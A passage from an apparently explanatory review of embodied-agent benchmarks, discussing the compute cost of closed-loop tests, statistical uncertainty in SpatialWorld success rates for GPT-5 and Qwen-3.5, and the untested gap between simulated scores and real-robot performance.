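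Closed-loop tests also take a lot of computing and time. Gao and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU hours for the open models alone, and each Mine Odyssey task can take up to six hours. Testers therefore tend to use few tasks or run each one only once, as Huang and colleagues did for planning and robot control. On SpatialWorld's 655 physical tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 14.4% of the time and Qwen-3.5 12.2%, but GPT-5's rate has a margin of error of almost three points, so its lead could be due to chance.

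It is also unknown how well any of these scores predict success in a real home or street. Felicia and colleagues list the move from simulation to reality among six major unsolved problems for such agents, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no physical robots. No one appears to have compared SpatialWorld scores with a physical robot's success, as was done for ManipBench. ActSpace-Bench uses real photographs, but its agent can only look around, not open a cupboard or move the kettle to see what is behind it.
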